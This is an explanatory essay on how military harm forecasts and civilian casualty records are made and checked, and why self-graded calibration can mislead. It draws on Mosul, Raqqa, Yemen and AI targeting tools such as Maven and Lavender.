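# When an AI system grades its harm forecasts against outcomes it measured itself

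## Harm forecasts, damage assessments and the argument from calibration

A harm forecast is a probability, stated before an action, that the action will kill or injure civilians or do some other named harm. Armed forces use software to help them make a rough version of such forecasts before air strikes. Checking the forecasts requires comparing them with what happened, and the fullest record of that often comes from the force that dropped the bombs. An AI system that predicts harm and also logs the outcomes is in the same position. A self-graded forecast is one that a system or organisation makes and then scores against outcomes it recorded itself. This section uses the military case as the test because it is the best documented.

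The true outcome is what happened, and the recorded outcome is what the measuring party wrote down. On 1 April 2018, a US air strike near El Burr, Somalia, killed at least three civilians: a woman, a child and a teenage boy. US Africa Command had already acknowledged the first two deaths, but it added the boy only in 2025, after civil society organisations sent in information and the command reviewed the footage again with new methods. The recorded outcome therefore changed seven years after the strike, although the true outcome had not. The case appears in the *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025, from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense).

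### Before the strike: the collateral damage estimate

On 17 March 2017, two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building in west Mosul, Iraq, were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres of them. US forces dropped a guided bomb on the building. The strike went so badly that it was documented at length, which makes it a useful case to study.

The first step is ordinarily a collateral damage estimate, the military's forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects. Writers with military experience describe the method in Just Security, an online forum on law and security. Analysts draw a circle around the aim point, using the collateral effects radius, the distance within which the chosen weapon could do unintended harm. They look for civilians and protected buildings inside the circle and, if they find any, alter the attack. They can delay the fuse so that the bomb bursts indoors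 and the walls contain the blast, change the aircraft's heading, move the aim point, or use a structure in between as a shield. They calculate how many people the strike may kill or injure only if civilians remain at risk after these changes.

That figure draws on population density, the strength of the buildings and the hour of the attack. Fresh intelligence about who uses a building overrides the standard values. Commanders then use the figure to judge whether the attack is lawful, since the law of war forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The figure also helps determine who may approve the strike. For example, an estimate of two civilian deaths might send the decision up to a one-star general. Doctrine used to set a numerical casualty cut-off for deciding who could approve a strike. The Pentagon removed it in 2018, according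 to Defense Daily, a trade publication, though approval still depends on how many civilian casualties the rules of engagement allow.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out five levels of analysis: initial analysis, guided munitions, choice of weapon, refined analysis and casualty analysis. Trained and certified analysts carry them out using reference tables of weapon effects and population density. A strike that clears one of the first four levels goes ahead without a casualty figure, which amounts to a forecast of no deaths or almost none. When analysts do produce a figure, it is a number of casualties, not a probability. To grade it as a harm forecast, someone would first have to specify how often strikes with an estimate of zero, or of two, should be expected to hurt anyone.

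The planners in Mosul made no estimate just before the strike, not even an informal one. According to documents that Defense Daily found, released under the Freedom of Information Act, the officer who approved the strike gave two reasons: the threat to the Iraqi troops was immediate, and earlier study of civilian movements had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be in the building. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days.

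### After the strike: was the target hit?

Intelligence analysts then do most of the battle damage assessment, using drone video and other overhead imagery. They mainly check whether the weapon hit its target and had the effect the commander wanted. By that measure the Mosul strike succeeded, because the bomb killed both snipers. It also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died.

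In *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an assessment that Congress required, McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) report that US rules left the check for damage outside the target boundary optional until 2019. Since then commanders have had to carry out this check, and analysts compare the result with the estimate from before the strike. In this official comparison, the same organisation supplies both the forecast and the record of damage.

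Analysts who do look may still miss casualties. Video from above cannot show bodies under a collapsed roof, and in the campaign against Islamic State, commanders competed for too few surveillance aircraft. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of US operations in Afghanistan in 2010, where assessments from air video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases in which investigators on the ground later found them. All 21 cases were investigated on the ground, so the figure is not a miss rate for strikes in general, but it does show that video without visible casualties is weak evidence that nobody was hurt. "No civilian harm recorded" may mean that someone searched the site and found nobody hurt, or that nobody looked.

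### The civilian harm assessment

The third step is a separate review of whether the strike harmed civilians. *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), the Department of Defense's instruction on civilian harm, requires a command to promptly begin an assessment when it finds or receives information that its operations may have caused civilian casualties. The information may come from an aircrew, the damage assessment, or outsiders such as journalists, aid groups and relatives, and without it no review starts.

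A civilian harm assessment cell at the command collects the information and first tries to match it to a US operation by date, time and place. If no operation fits, the reviewers may recommend going no further. This step relies on the military's own logs, which McNerney and colleagues found incomplete in places, partly because staff typed some strike entries by hand. If the case proceeds, the cell or another unit weighs the evidence. Nobody directly involved in the strike may take part, so the reviewers are separate from the crew and the planners, but they belong to the same organisation, and the commander or a delegate approves the result.

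The standard for counting a case as civilian harm is "more likely than not", which the Department of Defense defines as the command's best understanding based on the information available at the time. Imagery is not required. A case counts as harm if there is reason to believe that a strike hurt civilians and no greater reason to believe that it did not. This is a modest standard on paper, but McNerney and colleagues concluded that the military applied a stricter one in practice.

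Any such threshold also records each uncertain report as either harm or no harm. If ten reports each have a 40% chance of being true, on average four of them describe real harm, but the record will contain none. If each has a 60% chance, the record will contain ten harmful strikes when the expected number is six.

The Mosul strike took a heavier route, a full command investigation with two inspections of the site, and the investigators established that 101 civilians had been sheltering at the bottom of the building. Visits of that kind were rare in the campaign. For 2025 the Department of War lists three air strikes in Yemen that more likely than not harmed civilians, with 153 people killed and 243 injured in all. The deadliest hit the port of Ras Isa on 17 April and killed 80. In none of the three did the unit involved interview witnesses or visit the site, because the area was contested;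 the findings rest on US intelligence, imagery and open sources. Another 15 reported incidents in Yemen were still under assessment on 1 February 2026. (For the strike near Saada on 28 April, the department's table has 68 killed and 47 injured, and its text has the two numbers the other way round. Only the table fits the total.)

The definition of a civilian death can also keep people out of the record. The Department of War leaves out members of the civilian population who, in its judgement, lost their protection by engaging in hostilities, so a death can be known and still not count as a civilian death. This is less of a problem for a harm forecast if the forecast and the record use the same definition and readers of the score know which one it is.

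### Calibration, ranking and the Brier score

Suppose a system assigns a probability of civilian harm to each of 1,250 strikes beforehand, and the force then records which strikes harmed civilians. All figures here are invented.

| Forecast probability of harm | Strikes | Recorded as harmful | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 40% |

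Forecasts are calibrated if the outcome occurs in a share p of the cases given probability p. These forecasts meet that standard in every row, but only against the recorded outcomes in the third column. Checking their calibration against the truth would require a column of true outcomes, which the force does not have.

Calibration differs from ranking, which is the ability to put riskier cases above safer ones. A forecaster who assigned 4% to every strike would be perfectly calibrated overall, because 50 of the 1,250 strikes were recorded as harmful, but could not tell a commander which of two strikes was more dangerous. Halving each forecast in the table, to 0.5%, 5% and 20%, would leave the ranking unchanged, but the forecasts would then add up to 25 harmful strikes, half the number recorded.

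A common measure of ranking is how often a randomly drawn harmful strike had a higher forecast than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting as half. The table's forecasts and the halved ones both score about 84%. The lazy forecaster scores 50%, the same as random guessing. Ranking is enough for a commander choosing between two ways to attack the same target, but one who must weigh expected deaths against a military gain also needs the level to be right.

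The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all cases, where p is the forecast probability of harm and y is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

The score rewards calibration and ranking together, so a forecaster can score decently while failing at one of them. The original forecasts score 0.032, the halved ones 0.034 and the lazy forecaster 0.038, where lower is better. The halved forecasts beat the perfectly calibrated lazy ones even though they predict only half of the recorded harm. In practice, the outcome y also comes from the record.

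### The argument from calibration

Nobody seems to have compiled a table like this for the US military's estimates. A 2018 study co-authored by Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, found that nobody had ever calibrated the estimation process against real-world data. It proposed comparing past estimates with operational data, which might expose overestimates as well as underestimates. A Joint Staff study had called for much the same in 2010. When Defense Daily asked Lewis, shortly before Joe Biden took office, how well the estimation software worked, he replied that "we don't really have an answer". According to an article in Just Security, updates to the method draw on lessons from earlier operations, which has some value but doesn't amount to a tally of forecasts against outcomes. The method is still in use; the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) list a casualty worksheet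 and estimation software among the materials for their analysts' course.

Suppose someone did the comparison, using the military's own assessments as the record, and the rows matched. Concluding from this that the forecasts are right would require three premises.

1. The record is close to complete: it shows nearly all the harm that occurred, and little that did not.
2. The record's errors are unrelated to the forecast's errors.
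3. The graded cases represent the cases to be forecast.

Conclusion: forecasts that match the record are accurate.

This reasoning is sound where its premises hold. Weather services rely on something like it every day, and their forecasts don't affect how much rain a gauge collects.

For air strikes, one problem with the first premise is the word "close". Harm is rare in the table's first row, so a record can be right about almost every strike and still miss much of the harm. If 20 of the 1,000 strikes had harmed civilians and the record showed only 10 of them, it would be correct for 99% of strikes but miss half of the harmful ones. Independent counts of civilian harm are often far higher than the military's.

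The second premise matters more the less the first one holds. Two measurements have independent errors if, for a given true outcome, a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely. An outsider can correct for harm that a record misses at random, after learning how much it misses. But if the record misses the same people as the forecast, it counts the forecast's worst failures as successes. The Mosul strike shows how this could happen. Before the strike, the available information about civilian movements suggested that the building held few people or none. If the only check afterwards had been a video of the collapsed roof, it might well have suggested the same. Giving the check to another organisation would not have helped if that organisation had watched the same video.

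As for the third premise, the easiest strikes to grade are those planned in advance, with an intelligence file, a full estimate and video. Strikes in defence of troops under fire often lack these. McNerney and colleagues report that the staff who reviewed casualty reports in Iraq and Syria often had the most difficulty finding video and damage assessments for such strikes. Good results on planned strikes would be weak evidence about hurried ones, where there is less time to notice civilians. The Mosul strike might not have appeared in the table, since its planners made no estimate that anyone could grade.

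## Military counts of civilian deaths compared with investigations on the ground

The argument from calibration depends on the record showing nearly all the harm. To test that premise for air strikes, we need an independent count of deaths, made by people outside the force that carried out the strikes. Some of the best independent counts come from the war against Islamic State. A US-led coalition bombed towns in Iraq and Syria from 2014 onwards, and journalists and human rights groups could visit many of them once the fighting had moved on.

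Military counts and ground investigations can be compared by deaths, incidents or rates, and the choice affects the result. If a military records ten car strikes that killed one civilian each but misses a strike on a building that killed 30, it has found ten of the 11 incidents but only a quarter of the deaths. The rate is the share of all strikes that harmed civilians. It matters most for a harm forecast, which gives a probability for each strike. It is also the hardest to measure, because someone has to visit and count the strikes that harmed no civilians too.

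### A survey of 103 strike sites in Iraq

For *The Uncounted*, published in The New York Times Magazine, the journalists Khan and Gopal (2017) investigated air strikes on the ground in three parts of Nineveh province in northern Iraq: downtown Shura, a small town that most people left during heavy fighting; downtown Qaiyara, a suburban municipality; and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood of eastern Mosul. In each area they visited the site of every air strike they could identify from the period of Islamic State rule, 103 in all.

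The investigators went from door to door, mapped the damage and compared satellite images from before and after, rather than starting from a list of alleged deaths. They excluded houses wrecked by ground combat or revenge demolitions. They interviewed hundreds of witnesses and survivors, dug for bomb fragments, and searched the rubble for weapons, literature or remains that would suggest Islamic State had used the building. To work out what each strike might have been aimed at, they mapped the houses where members of the group had lived and obtained more than 100 sets of coordinates that informants had passed on. They checked every alleged death with local administrators, security forces or health officials.

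Investigation on the ground found deaths that nobody had reported. In Qaiyara, a strike collapsed a staircase onto children hiding under it, killing Riam, aged eight, and Daoud, aged five. No public database listed their deaths, and the coalition had not investigated them.

The Iraqi Air Force was bombing the same towns, so Khan and Gopal had to work out who had carried out each strike. They gave the coordinates to US Air Force analysts at Al Udeid, the base in Qatar that ran the air campaign, who compared them with the coalition's strike log. The analysts classed 30 sites as probable coalition strikes because the log had a strike within 50 metres of each.

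The log had errors, though. The nearest strike it listed to Qaiyara's water-sanitation plant was 600 metres away, but the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. For the town's main bridge, it listed only a strike on a truck 150 metres away, but a coalition video showed a direct hit on the bridge. A coalition spokesman said aircraft had struck there several times within an hour and only one strike had been logged. Khan and Gopal therefore also counted the 65 sites within 600 metres of a logged strike.

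| Sites included | Sites | Sites where civilians died | Share | 95% interval | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 | 20% | 10–37% | at least 21 |
| Within 600 metres | 65 | 15 | 23% | 15–35% | at least 54 |
| All air strikes, coalition or Iraqi | 103 | about one in five | about 20% | – | 75 |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples, and give the range of underlying rates reasonably consistent with the counts. The formula assumes that the strikes are independent random draws. Strikes on one town tend to share informants and targets, so mistakes probably cluster and the real uncertainty is wider. The rate also differed a lot among the three areas. In Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes killed civilians, 43 people in all, compared with roughly one strike in eight in the other two areas combined.

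The rate barely changes with the attribution rule. Khan told Airwars, a London non-profit that tracks reports of civilian harm, that this shocked her because she had expected the Iraqi Air Force to do much worse than the coalition (*Counting the Uncounted*, 2017). The two air forces may have been similar, but errors in the log could also have mixed their strikes together and made them look more alike than they were.

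#### Where "31 times" comes from

By the coalition's own data, 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157. Khan and Gopal concluded that the true rate was one in five, 31 times as high.

The comparison is between a sample from three built-up areas and a rate for the whole of Iraq. Sampling error can't explain the difference, since even 10%, the bottom of the interval under the strict rule, is about 15 times the official rate. The choice of places might explain some of it. As a hypothetical example, if a fifth of the 14,000 strikes hit towns like these and 20% of those killed civilians, while the rest hit empty desert and killed none, the national rate would be 4%, about six times the official rate. The units may also differ, because the coalition included artillery attacks in its strike figures and the journalists left them out.

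Khan and Gopal had reasons to think that their sample instead understated civilian deaths. It left out western Mosul, where the war may have killed the most civilians, and it ended before a December 2016 rule change let more commanders call in strikes. Gopal told Airwars that a large local tribe had worked with US forces for years, so the coalition probably had better informants in Nineveh than in Anbar province. These reasons are plausible, but they don't provide an estimate for the whole country.

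A fairer test is to compare the two records for the same strikes. When Khan spoke to Airwars, the coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths, including the 21 at sites that Air Force analysts had classed as probable coalition strikes. The detection rate, the share of harmful strikes that the coalition's record shows as harmful, was therefore zero in this sample. Airwars' article wrongly presents "31 times" as a comparison within the survey areas, where no ratio exists because the official number was zero.

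Six strikes is a small sample. A record that included one in three harmful strikes would still omit all six about 9% of the time. A record that included one in five would omit all 15 strikes counted under the wider rule about 4% of the time, although some of those may have been Iraqi strikes that the coalition had no reason to list. The survey is therefore good evidence that the coalition missed most of the harmful strikes in these three places, but much weaker evidence of the size of the gap for Iraq as a whole.

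The coalition had looked into at least one of the 15. On 20 April 2015, aircraft bombed an electrical substation in Aden, and Khan and Gopal established that at least 18 civilians died. Airwars had sent the allegation to the coalition, which announced months later that it had "insufficient evidence" that the strike had harmed civilians, although videos of wounded children were on YouTube.

The military can also accept that it killed a civilian but leave the death out of its public count. In September 2015 the coalition bombed two houses in Mosul and killed four members of the Razzo family. Within six weeks it had assessed the report of civilian deaths as credible, but the deaths stayed out of the public tally for more than a year. A spokesman called this "an administrative oversight". Anyone grading forecasts would need to know whether they were using the internal record or the published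 one.

### Raqqa

Amnesty International and Airwars worked differently in Raqqa, the Syrian city that Islamic State treated as its capital until the coalition and its local partners captured it in 2017. They started from allegations by local sources, who blamed the coalition for more than 3,000 civilian deaths in almost 500 incidents.

According to Airwars' *At least 1,600 civilians died in US-led Coalition actions at Raqqa* (2019), Amnesty's researchers spent about two months in the city over four visits, investigated more than 200 strike locations and interviewed more than 400 witnesses and survivors. Airwars' staff reviewed thousands of social media posts and other open sources. More than 3,000 volunteers searched satellite images to work out when each of about 11,000 buildings was hit.

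The two organisations concluded that coalition strikes had killed at least 1,600 civilians. They had names for more than 1,000 of the dead. Amnesty had verified 641 of these names on the ground, and there were reports from several sources for the other names.

The coalition had admitted 159 deaths by then. The number had reached 178 when RAND, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, published a review of the battle in March 2022. Raqqa-SL's *Civilian Casualties*, a reposted article by RAND, gives 744 as the number of civilians whom outside investigators had identified and whose deaths they attributed to US strikes, with reports of hundreds more. (Some press reports have 774.)

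The military's count of 178 deaths is 28% of the number of names Amnesty verified, 24% of RAND's 744 and 11% of 1,600. These shares may overstate how many of the deaths found by outside investigators the military also found, because they only compare totals. If some of the 178 were people the investigators never identified, the military found fewer than 178 of the people on the investigators' lists.

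Some of the incidents missing from the military count were large. On 25 September 2017 an air strike destroyed a five-storey building where four families were sheltering in the basement. Airwars and Amnesty counted at least 32 dead, including 20 children. The coalition dismissed the report as "non-credible".

RAND's researchers traced many such dismissals to the standard of proof. An earlier example is the strike on 20 March 2017 on a former school that US forces believed 30 Islamic State fighters were using. Officials reviewed the imagery after reports of civilian deaths, saw no clear sign of civilians in the rubble and rejected the reports. Human Rights Watch then sent people to the site, learned from survivors that displaced families had been living there, and listed 40 dead by name. The military changed its finding to credible. RAND's team saw the same pattern dozens of times, according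 to Raqqa-SL, although few of those cases were reopened because of work by Human Rights Watch.

### Deaths and incidents across whole campaigns

Totals for longer periods show gaps of a similar size. Airwars (2023) tracked at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the coalition's actions in Iraq and Syria, while the coalition admitted 1,437. McNerney and colleagues compared the US military's figures for 2019 with outside estimates, including the United Nations mission's count for Afghanistan.

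| Place and period | Military count of deaths | Independent count | Military count as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raqqa, 2017 | 178 | 744 to 1,600 or more | 24% to 11% |
| Iraq and Syria, to June 2023 | 1,437 | at least 8,198 | 18% |
| Afghanistan, 2019 | 108 | 559 | 19% |
| Syria, 2019 | 21 | 490 to 1,118 | 4% to 2% |

The rows are not independent, because Airwars contributed to three of them and the total for Iraq and Syria includes Raqqa. The 2019 Syria row compares a count of deaths from US strikes with estimates for the whole coalition. Afghanistan is the most useful check, because a different organisation made the count and interviewed witnesses. The military's share there was about the same as in the other rows.

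A 2018 Joint Staff review examined 191 incidents in Iraq and Syria that the military had accepted as credible. Military sources had helped identify 168 of them (88%), yet outside reports accounted for 58% of the casualties that the military identified from 2015 to 2017. McNerney and colleagues attribute this difference to the kind of strike. Aircrews and analysts are good at spotting a few people in the open or in a vehicle, but much worse at spotting people inside a building, where a single strike tends to kill more people. Without outside reports, the military would have missed most of the casualties, even though its list of incidents would have looked nearly complete.

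The military had already accepted all 191 incidents, so the review couldn't show how many others the military had missed. The acceptance rate for reports can't show that either. By the end of June 2017, the coalition had completed 101 assessments of alleged incidents in Mosul and accepted 43, according to Airwars. Across the campaign, the rate could be much lower. US Central Command had accepted 216, or 16%, of the 1,311 reports that The New York Times later obtained. Some of the rejected reports were surely wrong, and deaths like those of Riam and Daoud were never reported. Only an on-site survey of every strike in an area, like Khan and Gopal's, can give a rate without relying on someone to report the deaths.

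### The military's objections

In September 2017 Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had recently commanded the coalition, argued in Foreign Policy that reports of civilian casualties were "vastly inflated". He wrote that his critics couldn't make the detailed assessments that the coalition made and often relied on thin information "phoned in or posted by questionable sources". The Lowy Institute's *War reporting 101* made a similar argument and added that some people use the media to spread claims they know to be false.

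Townsend had a point about raw allegations. In Raqqa, local sources alleged more than 3,000 deaths, and Amnesty and Airwars accepted about half. But poor sources can also make a count too low. Airwars' director, Chris Woods, thought his organisation might be missing many deaths in Iraq, where local reporting was weaker than in other countries it monitored. Khan's check supports him. Her sample in downtown Qaiyara included 13 strikes that had killed civilians, but she was certain of only two matches with Airwars' database. Townsend also wrote two months before Khan and Gopal published and well before Amnesty finished its work in Raqqa. Neither investigation depended on phoned-in reports.

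Witnesses on the ground can mislead investigators too. Khan and Gopal visited with different companions, including a blacksmith and federal police officers, to guard against bias. They noted that their witnesses leaned towards the government, because the authorities let only such people return. The families of Islamic State members had fled or were in camps, so the survey left out any of their children killed in the strikes. People may also have been reluctant to discuss some deaths in front of a police officer. These biases would mostly make the count too low.

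#### Who killed them, and were they civilians?

Determining who caused each death is a more serious difficulty. Islamic State's snipers and mines killed people in Raqqa throughout the battle. Kurdish forces reported recovering the bodies of 4,000 civilians from the rubble, but *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022) notes that it remains unclear how they died. Investigators who blamed the coalition for every body found under a collapsed building would misattribute some deaths.

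It's hard to defend the military's number on these grounds, though. Airwars' *UK Inquiry into Mosul and Raqqa 2018* (2018) put the deaths caused by all sides in Raqqa at 2,400 or more. If that is roughly right, the military's count of 178 could be complete only if the coalition caused about 7% of them. But the coalition fired at least 21,000 munitions into the city in four months, and its Syrian partners had nothing heavier than 120-millimetre mortars. Mosul is less clear, because the Iraqi Air Force was also bombing the city. Khan and Gopal's strict rule avoids most of this problem, since US Air Force analysts matched those 30 sites to the coalition's log.

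Islamic State fighters often lived among civilians, so either could easily be mistaken for the other. In Qaiyara, Khan and Gopal counted 19 men, eight women and 16 children aged 14 or under among the 43 dead. Even under the extreme assumption that all the men were fighters, 24 women and children would remain. The coalition had acknowledged one civilian death in or near the town, and it wasn't one of these.

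#### Who has the better information?

The Department of War says its counts differ from others because outside organisations use different methods, some rely heavily on media reports, and none has the military's planning data and intelligence. This is true, and it matters for some questions, such as whether a US aircraft was overhead at the time. But according to a Just Security article setting out Amnesty's findings, planning data wouldn't reveal who was inside a building when the bomb hit it, which survivors and neighbours often know.

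The military's advantage ought to be greatest in its strike log. An Air Force captain who assessed casualty reports told Khan and Gopal that the coalition had "100 percent accountability" for where its weapons landed, but the videos of the water plant and the bridge contradict this. When Amnesty sent in 86 allegations about Raqqa that it considered new, the coalition replied that it had already dealt with 43. It had accepted some of these and rejected others because they didn't match its strike records. It asked for more information about the remaining 43.

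The military has also tended to move towards the outsiders' view when it has had more information. McNerney and colleagues describe several cases in which the military rejected a report about a strike on a building, then reversed its decision after finding more of its own footage that showed casualties. They concluded that the military's practice led to systematic under-counting in some cases.

Security often rules out site visits, and the coalition gave this as its reason for rarely making them. That reason was less convincing in Raqqa after the battle. Donatella Rovera, who led Amnesty's work there, says in The World's *Pentagon’s civilian death count was off by a factor of 10* that she saw US soldiers being driven around the city while she was investigating. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the air campaign from Al Udeid, acknowledged the limits of his side's information.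 He told Khan and Gopal that his people saw what they could from altitude, and that finding the truth would also take talking to people on the ground.

*Response to the New York Times Civilian Casualty Files*, a later critique from the US Air Force's Air University, points out that Khan's fieldwork covered only 103 strikes. The main weakness is that these strikes came from three chosen areas, which are not a random sample of Iraq. If chosen at random, 103 strikes would easily be enough to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 0.6%. The critique also stresses that Iraqi forces facing Islamic State requested most of the hurried strikes, which is relevant to who was responsible for the deaths but not to how many there were.

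The military did not rebut the Iraqi cases individually in any of its replies. More than a month before publication, Khan and Gopal sent the coalition the names, photographs, witness contacts and satellite images for every alleged death within 360 metres of a logged strike. In December 2017, weeks after the article appeared, they told Airwars that they had still received no answer about any of these deaths.

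The objections justify a wide range for the true number of deaths, but the record for this campaign was still not close to complete. For it to have been, the objections would have to rule out about three-quarters of the 744 deaths in Raqqa and all of the harmful strikes in the Iraqi sample.

### The figures for 2025

The newest official count, the Department of War's 153 deaths in Yemen, is based on similar evidence. The department reached it without visiting the sites or interviewing witnesses, but wrote that it had "a significant amount of reliable information" about each of the three strikes.

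The 15 Yemen cases that the department had yet to decide came from reports by non-governmental organisations. If all 15 proved real, the department would so far have recorded three of 18 harmful incidents. The share of deaths left unrecorded could be much smaller, because the two deadliest strikes account for 148 of the 153 recorded deaths and the open cases might involve far fewer people. Someone grading forecasts for the campaign today would have to count the open cases as harmless or leave them out, and either choice could understate the harm.

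The department reported no civilian deaths from its 2025 operations elsewhere. That zero is a finding about what happened on the ground in the June strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, but for the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific it depends largely on who counts as a civilian, so people can dispute it while agreeing on how many died. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the total leaves out everyone who died on the boats. The department describes the campaign as one against "narco-terrorists" and refers readers to its legal definitions of civilians and combatants.

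The same annual report includes one case that the military did examine on the ground. On 27 January 2018, a US ground operation with air support in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, killed eight civilians and injured 14. The assessors had witness interviews and site visits as well as intelligence, imagery and open sources. This is a single case, and troops had been on the ground during the operation, so it can't prove that visits would have changed the findings on air strikes elsewhere. The casualties also entered the annual figures eight years late, so a forecaster who had checked the 2018 record at the time would have marked the operation as harmless.

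## How AI is used before and after a strike

The military counts from Iraq and Syria were mostly made by people who watched video and weighed reports. Since then, the US military has started using AI for much of the work of choosing targets and has tried it on data about civilians. Far more is publicly known about how AI finds targets than about whether anyone uses it to forecast or record civilian deaths.

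### Maven and the war in Iran

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts keep up with a growing amount of drone video. Its computer vision software, which recognises objects in images, now also searches satellite pictures and radar data. The Maven Smart System, a platform from the US company Palantir, puts the results on one screen with other intelligence so that staff can choose and rank targets.

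The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes, according to a commentary, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

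"Supported" could mean anything from finding a target to displaying a map. Public descriptions of Maven cover finding and ranking targets, not stating a probability that a strike will hurt civilians. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, similarly says in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

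Maven's accuracy in recognising objects also varies, and can fall below 30% in deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Even when Maven detects an object correctly, a commander may know little about who is there. In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, identifies one of the men inside as Barakat, a farm labourer on his way home from an olive press. He lost his right arm, and two of his friends died. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review, so anyone who graded the detection against the military's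 record would count it as a success.

The official record of civilian harm is thinner for Iran than for Iraq and Syria. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, knew of "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions", according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Airwars has recorded reports of hundreds of incidents, though many of those reports may turn out to be wrong. A system that forecast no civilian harm from any strike would still have matched almost the whole official record at that point.

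### Civilian data and the Pentagon's prototype assistant

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose staff fell from about 40 to nine during 2025, has tried to give commanders more information about civilians. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes a "civilian environment layer" for the Maven Smart System's shared map display, which headquarters use during operations. The centre designed the layer to support targeting, intelligence, planning and other tasks, and a specialist adapted it for the staff who deal with civilian harm at the major commands. Better data on where civilians are could improve collateral damage estimates, but the department gives no figures on whether it has.

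The centre also built a prototype AI assistant by loading its knowledge base on civilian harm into AskSage, the Army's general AI platform, so that staff could quickly analyse data on the civilian environment during an operation. It then worked with a company to test a version that ran with Maven. In the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercise, civil affairs staff, who handle relations with local populations, validated this kind of data in 97% less time. Representatives of three Army corps asked for access to improved versions.

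The 97% is the time saved in one exercise, so a check that used to take 100 minutes would take three. The figure doesn't measure how often the validated data were right, and a tool that instantly approved every entry would have saved even more time.

The department describes the assistant as a tool for analysing what staff know about civilians in an area. The Intercept, however, described the result as a shorter time "to produce civilian assessments", which makes it sound as though the tool judges whether a strike harmed anyone. Someone assessing a strike could also use information about civilians in the area, but the department doesn't report that anyone has used the assistant for this.

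### The check behind Lavender's 90%

Israel's Lavender system is a rare case of military targeting software with a public accuracy figure. Lavender flagged people with apparent links to Hamas, and at one stage it had identified 37,000 potential targets, according to Airwars. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in 2024 that, about two weeks into the war in Gaza, Israeli intelligence staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred of the people it flagged. They judged that Lavender was right about the person's affiliation in 90% of cases, and the army then approved its wide use. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

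If the account is right, taking a sample was sensible. For a sample of 300 people, for example, a result of 90% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 86–93%, so sampling error is a minor concern. If the 90% rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such affiliation.

A bigger worry is that the staff presumably checked the names against the army's own intelligence, some of which Lavender may also have used. If a file linked a man to Hamas because he had someone else's old phone, the software and the reviewer could make the same mistake. Later checks of individual names were much lighter. An Israeli intelligence source described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human".

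The 90% is the share of flagged people whose affiliation the reviewers confirmed, so it also doesn't measure the accuracy of a harm forecast. If a strike killed a correctly identified fighter at home with his family, Lavender's output would count as correct no matter how many relatives died.

### What satellites can see after a strike

After a strike, software can compare satellite images to find damaged buildings over a wide area, including places that investigators can't reach. *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (2024) presents a simple method that uses free radar images. For each ten-metre square of ground, the software measures how much the average radar reflection changed between a period before the damage and a period after it. It divides that change by the square's normal variation, so that places where reflections vary all the time, such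 as a busy airport, don't appear damaged. It then averages the results over each building's outline and flags buildings whose average exceeds a threshold.

The test covered 633,199 building outlines in 12 cities. The study measured how well the method ranked damaged buildings above undamaged ones, with 50% again meaning no better than guessing. Scores for individual Ukrainian cities ranged from 72% in Mariupol to 88% in Chernihiv, and the score for Gaza was 81%.

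A good ranking can still produce a poor list of damaged buildings when damage is rare. In Kharkiv, the ranking score was 82%, but fewer than 1% of the buildings were damaged. Three-quarters of the buildings the software flagged were undamaged, and it missed about two-thirds of the damaged ones.

Models that learn from examples have also done worse in cities they weren't trained on. A neural network from 2021 scored 90% when its developers trained and tested it on the same Syrian cities. When they trained it only on Aleppo, its average score in the other cities fell to 70%. Newer models may do better in new cities, but a model's score in one city is weak evidence of how well it will do in another.

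The reference data for the 2024 test came from United Nations analysts who marked damage by hand on satellite images. The images were taken from directly overhead, so the analysts could miss damage to the sides of buildings. This is a mild version of the problem with military video, because the software and the people checking it both rely on images taken from above.

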